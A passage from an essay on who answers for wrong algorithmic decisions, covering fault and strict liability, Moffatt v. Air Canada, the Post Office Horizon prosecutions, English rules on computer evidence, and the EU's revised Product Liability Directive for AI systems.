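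John Danaher, who argued that rule by even accurate algorithms can be illegitimate, goes further than Königs and welcomes some gaps. In a 2022 article he considers tragic choices, in which every option does a serious wrong, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. People can pretend that such a choice is easy, make it and carry the guilt, or delegate it. Danaher thinks that delegating some of these choices to machines could spare people a heavy moral and psychological burden.

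That relief helps the doctor, but the family of the patient who didn't get the bed may still want to ask someone why. The cleaner's case also isn't tragic in Danaher's sense. There is a right answer to whether his payslips are genuine, and councillors can publicly defend a policy on how many honest claimants to turn away. An institution under pressure to save money will be tempted to describe such policies as tragic choices and hand them to a model. Somebody would have to decide which choices are tragic enough to hand over, and there is no reason to excuse that person from answering for the decision.

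## Making someone answer without seeing inside

It could take years to work out who deserves blame for refusing the cleaner's claim, and he has rent to pay. The law could avoid much of that work by settling in advance who is liable when a decision is wrong. Suppose a statute made the benefits office owe the missing support plus a month's rent to anyone whose refusal a tribunal overturns. The cleaner would only have to prove that his claim was genuine. Nobody would need to explain the score of 74, and the city couldn't defend itself by blaming the company or the complexity of the model.

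Liability is probably the best defence of step 4 of the argument from checking, because an institution can pay compensation for a decision that nobody in it understands. How well liability works depends on what the injured person has to prove, which varies a good deal between kinds of liability.

### What the injured person has to prove

Under fault liability, people owe compensation for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. The cleaner would have to show that the city was careless, for instance because it never tested the model on irregular incomes. He could show this from the minutes and the trial report, without anyone reading the model's parameters. He would find it much harder to show that the carelessness caused him to lose his rent support.

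Suppose the model wrongly refuses 120 honest people with irregular hours. A city that had tested it would have bought a better model, which would have refused only 72 of them, so the failure to test harmed 48 people. But each of the 120 can show only a 40 per cent chance of being one of the 48, and a civil court in England normally requires claimants to show that they were more likely than not harmed by the carelessness. All 120 would therefore lose, unless somebody obtained the better model and ran it on their files to see whom it would have accepted.

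Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. In England, the keeper of a tiger generally pays for the injuries it causes, however good the cage was, so the victim has to prove that the tiger bit him but not how it got out. The victim must still be able to show the harm. A tribunal can identify a wrongful refusal of rent support fairly easily by comparing the payslips with the rules, but a lender can't be held liable for every wrong refusal if nobody can find out which of the refused applicants would have repaid. Strict liability also helps less where the victim must prove a defect, as with most products, because a defect in software may be as hard to detect as carelessness.

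An employer is also liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work. If a delivery driver runs into a parked car on her round, her employer pays, even if it chose and trained her well. The court compares her driving with that of a careful driver, so it doesn't need to know what she was thinking. But the employer is liable only if an employee did something wrong. A court might find that the caseworker reasonably relied on the score, and the law doesn't treat a model as a person who can be careless, so there may be no wrong for which the city is liable.

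In 2018 the legal scholar Ryan Abbott suggested that courts could judge some computers' acts by the standard they apply to a person doing the same job. A careful caseworker who had the cleaner's payslips would have paid him, so under this approach the city would be liable without anyone examining the model.

### An airline and its chatbot

A Canadian tribunal did something similar in 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt applied after flying, and the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

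Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It considered the chatbot part of the airline's website.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, and so had to prove fault. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had given it no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, but the tribunal didn't need any, because Moffatt had a screenshot, the correct policy was on another page, and the loss was the difference between two fares. The tribunal handles small claims and its decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would be hard to reject in a case with such clear evidence.

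Moffatt would have had a much harder time without the page that contradicted the chatbot. Hundreds of people who ran branches for the British Post Office had no evidence to contradict the computer's figures, and the courts accepted those figures.

### Horizon

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run most of Britain's post offices. From 1999 the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu system that calculated how much cash each branch should hold. When a branch held less than that, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself, as English law allows private bodies to do.

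A fault could create a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, in Scotland, was moving £8,000 in cash between two branches when the screen appeared to freeze. Each further key press recorded the transfer again, until Horizon showed £32,000. Somebody who sees the same sum four times can guess what has happened, but other faults changed a balance without leaving any sign on the screen.

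Solicitors Journal recounts that the Post Office knew Horizon had such faults and didn't tell the people it was prosecuting. Seema Misra argued at her trial in 2010 that the computer had caused the shortfalls at her branch, but she couldn't show how. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In a civil case, Lee Castleton disputed a shortfall of about £25,000 at his branch in Yorkshire, and the High Court held in 2007 that he had to prove the accounts were wrong. He lost, owed the Post Office £321,000 in costs and went bankrupt.

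Between 2000 and 2015 the Post Office obtained more than 700 convictions. In 2019, 555 sub-postmasters who had sued together proved in the High Court that Horizon was unreliable. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute, the first time it had overturned convictions that way.

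Horizon was easier to inspect than a neural network, and Fujitsu's engineers often found its faults. The sub-postmasters couldn't, because they had no access to the system's records and no training in reading them. The law also gave the Post Office no reason to look.

### The presumption that computers work

The law had once been stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer's statement out of evidence unless the party using it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

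In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended abolishing this rule without a replacement. The barrister Paul Marshall, cited in Solicitors Journal, calls that a "colossal" error. In his account, the Commission assumed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them, but Horizon had faults that operators did not cause and could not see. The Post Office had supported the change in its reply to the Commission's consultation. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the change took effect in 2000, the year prosecutions based on Horizon began.

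Since then, English courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it must prove that it worked. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that people without access to the system are unlikely to have the evidence needed to raise that doubt. Misra needed evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to prove that its system worked, and the Post Office held that evidence.

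Section 69 might not have protected her either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills and central computer had been working normally, so the prosecution didn't always need an expert. Section 69 was still in force in March 1998, when a jury convicted Narinder Aujla, a sub-postmaster in Dudley, of theft. His branch used Capture, the Post Office's accounting software before Horizon. He had covered small losses with his own money until they grew too large, and he went to prison over a loss of £10,000.

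The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent Aujla's case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Its *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* reports that in 1997, consultants working for another sub-postmaster's solicitors identified several faults in Capture that users wouldn't necessarily have noticed. A peer complained in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) that the Post Office had chosen to defend the conviction in an earlier Capture appeal.

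Honest disclosure would have helped more than either rule. The Ministry of Justice has warned that no change to the rules of evidence would deal with deliberate failures to disclose, Legal Cheek reported. A duty to disclose depends on the accuser's good faith, but an accuser who bears the burden of proof may lose the case by hiding the records. Somebody would also have to sign any assurance the accuser gave the court, though it could still be false.

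### Reform by court rules

The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence ran from January to April 2025. It proposed that any reform cover what software generates, such as the balances in an accounting program or an alert from fraud-detection software, and leave out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The ministry worried that cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked.

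Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to address that worry in March 2026 with an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. In other cases, prosecutors would have had to reasonably satisfy the court that the evidence was reliable.

Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, told the House that France, Germany and India had stricter rules and that their criminal courts still functioned. He took this comparison from a letter the minister had sent him, according to Parallel Parliament. The minister preferred to act through court rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

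Court rules have changed little so far. In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes them, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof, in every case with computer output, that the computer worked (*Minutes*, 2026). It approved some draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers. In its agenda, the committee described these as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence. One such condition, in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires proof that the information a person entered into a machine was accurate, but the same section expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set.

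The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* in June, and most of them took effect on 5 October. They don't amend the part on hearsay, where the drafts would have gone. A sub-postmaster on trial in December 2026 would still have to begin by casting doubt on the computer.

Machine learning makes the old debate partly obsolete. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that neither section 69 nor the presumption suits probabilistic systems. A program that adds up a branch's cash either works or doesn't, but a face-recognition system that picks the wrong person in 2 per cent of searches may be working as its makers intended even when it gets the person wrong. A jury would learn very little from proof that the system was "operating properly" and would need to know how often it errs on photographs like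 the one in the case.

Rule 707, proposed in the United States, would hold machine-generated evidence that no expert presents to the standard of reliability that applies to expert witnesses. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action on the rule for now, and the committee planned to study it further.

### The opposite presumption in European law

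The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive moves the burden of proof towards the manufacturer when a product injures someone. Under a 1985 directive, producers were already strictly liable, but the injured person had to prove the defect and its link to the harm. Member states must apply the revised directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, whether it comes inside a device or runs on the supplier's servers. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

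The injured person still starts with the burden of proof. But once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

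Another provision covers cases where the evidence is disclosed but nobody can interpret it. Suppose software sets a woman's dose of a blood thinner and she has a serious bleed, which can also happen on the correct dose. The manufacturer gives her lawyers the model's parameters and test data, but no expert can tell from them why the software chose that dose. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if she shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity.

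She doesn't have to explain why the AI makes proof so hard. To show that a defect is likely, she might prove that doctors would have given a patient with her kidney function half the dose, and that the software's other patients with poor kidneys had bled unusually often. The manufacturer can then rebut the presumption, perhaps with blood tests showing that she had taken a second drug.

The courts have to decide what "likely" requires. In Ireland, civil courts already ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so a claimant who meets this condition may have nearly proved her case anyway. The provision should help claimants more in countries whose courts require something closer to certainty.

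A sub-postmaster with similar rights could have asked for Fujitsu's list of known faults, and a refusal would have counted against the company. But the directive wouldn't have compensated sub-postmasters for their main losses. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy as such, so the cleaner can't use it to claim for his rent support.

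The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, importers and other suppliers of products, not offices that use them to make decisions. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. Makers of inscrutable models will presumably want to use it.

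In 2022 the European Commission had proposed a companion law for some of the remaining cases, the AI Liability Directive. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including claims against the users of AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved a relevant fault, and it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that it had. Such a rule might have helped the 120 people who could each show only a 40 per cent chance that the city's carelessness had harmed them.

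In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People in the cleaner's position must rely on national law, which differs between countries.

### When the party with the duty lacks the evidence

Even a clear legal duty can fall on someone who can't find out what happened. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describes an AI-assisted decision as the product of a chain of models, data sources, services and human interventions that several organisations may control. The organisation that must explain the decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Business systems often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds in force.

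Suppose the city refuses the cleaner in April, the company replaces the model in June, and the tribunal hears the case in October. The city can produce his payslips and the score of 74, but neither it nor the company can rerun the model that calculated the score from the payslips. Signed records and cryptographic commitments would help only if someone had set them up before April.

Strict liability makes this the city's problem instead of the cleaner's, which is a good reason to favour it. A city that expects to pay for refusals it can't defend has a motive to require in the contract that the company keep old versions of the model and reimburse the city when the model was at fault. A large city can insist on such terms, but a charity that uses a standard commercial product to screen applicants for emergency grants probably can't, and it may have to pay for errors it had no way to discover.

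Prosecutors may soon have the same difficulty with disclosure. They must look for material that could help the defence, which in a fraud case can mean searching millions of documents. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* warns that those who use AI for this depend on choices that private companies make and often keep as commercial secrets. It adds that important documents may look innocuous. An engineer's email reading "same as last week, told them to restart" could have led to a sub-postmaster's acquittal, although it contains neither "fault" nor "error". If the software ranked that email as irrelevant, the prosecutor might honestly but wrongly tell the court that she had disclosed everything important.

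### Unfair, silent or merely expensive

The most common objection to assigning liability in advance is that it makes people pay for things they couldn't control. This is a strong objection to punishing a caseworker, but a much weaker one to charging an organisation that chose the model, saves money by using it and could stop using it. Making the organisation pay also doesn't have to mean blaming it, just as a tiger's keeper can be liable for harm the animal causes without having done anything wrong.

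But liability assigned in advance can fall on the wrong people, as it effectively did at the Post Office. The Post Office treated sub-postmasters as answerable for shortfalls whatever the cause and left them to prove otherwise, although they could neither test Horizon nor repair it. It could do this because it wrote the contracts. An AI company that writes its customers' contracts can push liability onto them in the same way, and the customers can try to push it onto their staff. Liability is worth assigning in advance only if it goes to a party that can test the system, change it or stop using it, and if the law prevents that party from passing it to someone who can't.

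Compensation also doesn't explain what happened. The 555 claimants settled with the Post Office in December 2019 for about £58 million, but legal and funding costs left them roughly £12 million, or £20,000 each. Many also wanted to know who had known what, and finding out took a public inquiry. Even then, the Post Office's head of legal affairs during the litigation, who lives in Australia, declined to give oral evidence, and the inquiry's chair had no adequate means of compelling her. Her professional regulator later brought disciplinary proceedings over the refusal.

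A scheme that pays automatically may even make explanations rarer, because it leads to fewer hearings where anyone can ask questions. The city could pay the cleaner his extra month's rent immediately and never look at the model. A legislature can prevent this by keeping the right to an explanation separate from the right to money, so that accepting a payment doesn't end the inquiry.

Finally, an organisation may budget for its mistakes instead of preventing them. Suppose the office wrongly refuses 200 people a year and owes 1,000 for each error, while a reviewer costs 50,000 a year. If appeals uncover only 4 of the errors, the office pays 4,000, far less than the cost of one reviewer. If it had to find and compensate all 200, it would pay 200,000, enough to hire four reviewers. The incentive to prevent errors depends on how many are discovered, and liability alone does little to reveal them.

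Insurance can make the problem of hidden errors worse or better. If an insurer looks only at past claims, it will charge a small premium, and the office will pay almost nothing for those errors. An insurer that fears a large group claim has reason to find out how many errors there are, just as insurers have long inspected boilers before covering them. It could require an independent check of a random sample of refusals as a condition of cover.

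A legislature could also require offices to publish what they pay out, or forbid them to insure against part of that cost, much as English courts generally refuse to let people insure against criminal fines. But a city's uninsured losses come out of the budget that pays for rent support, whereas a private company's reduce its owners' profits.
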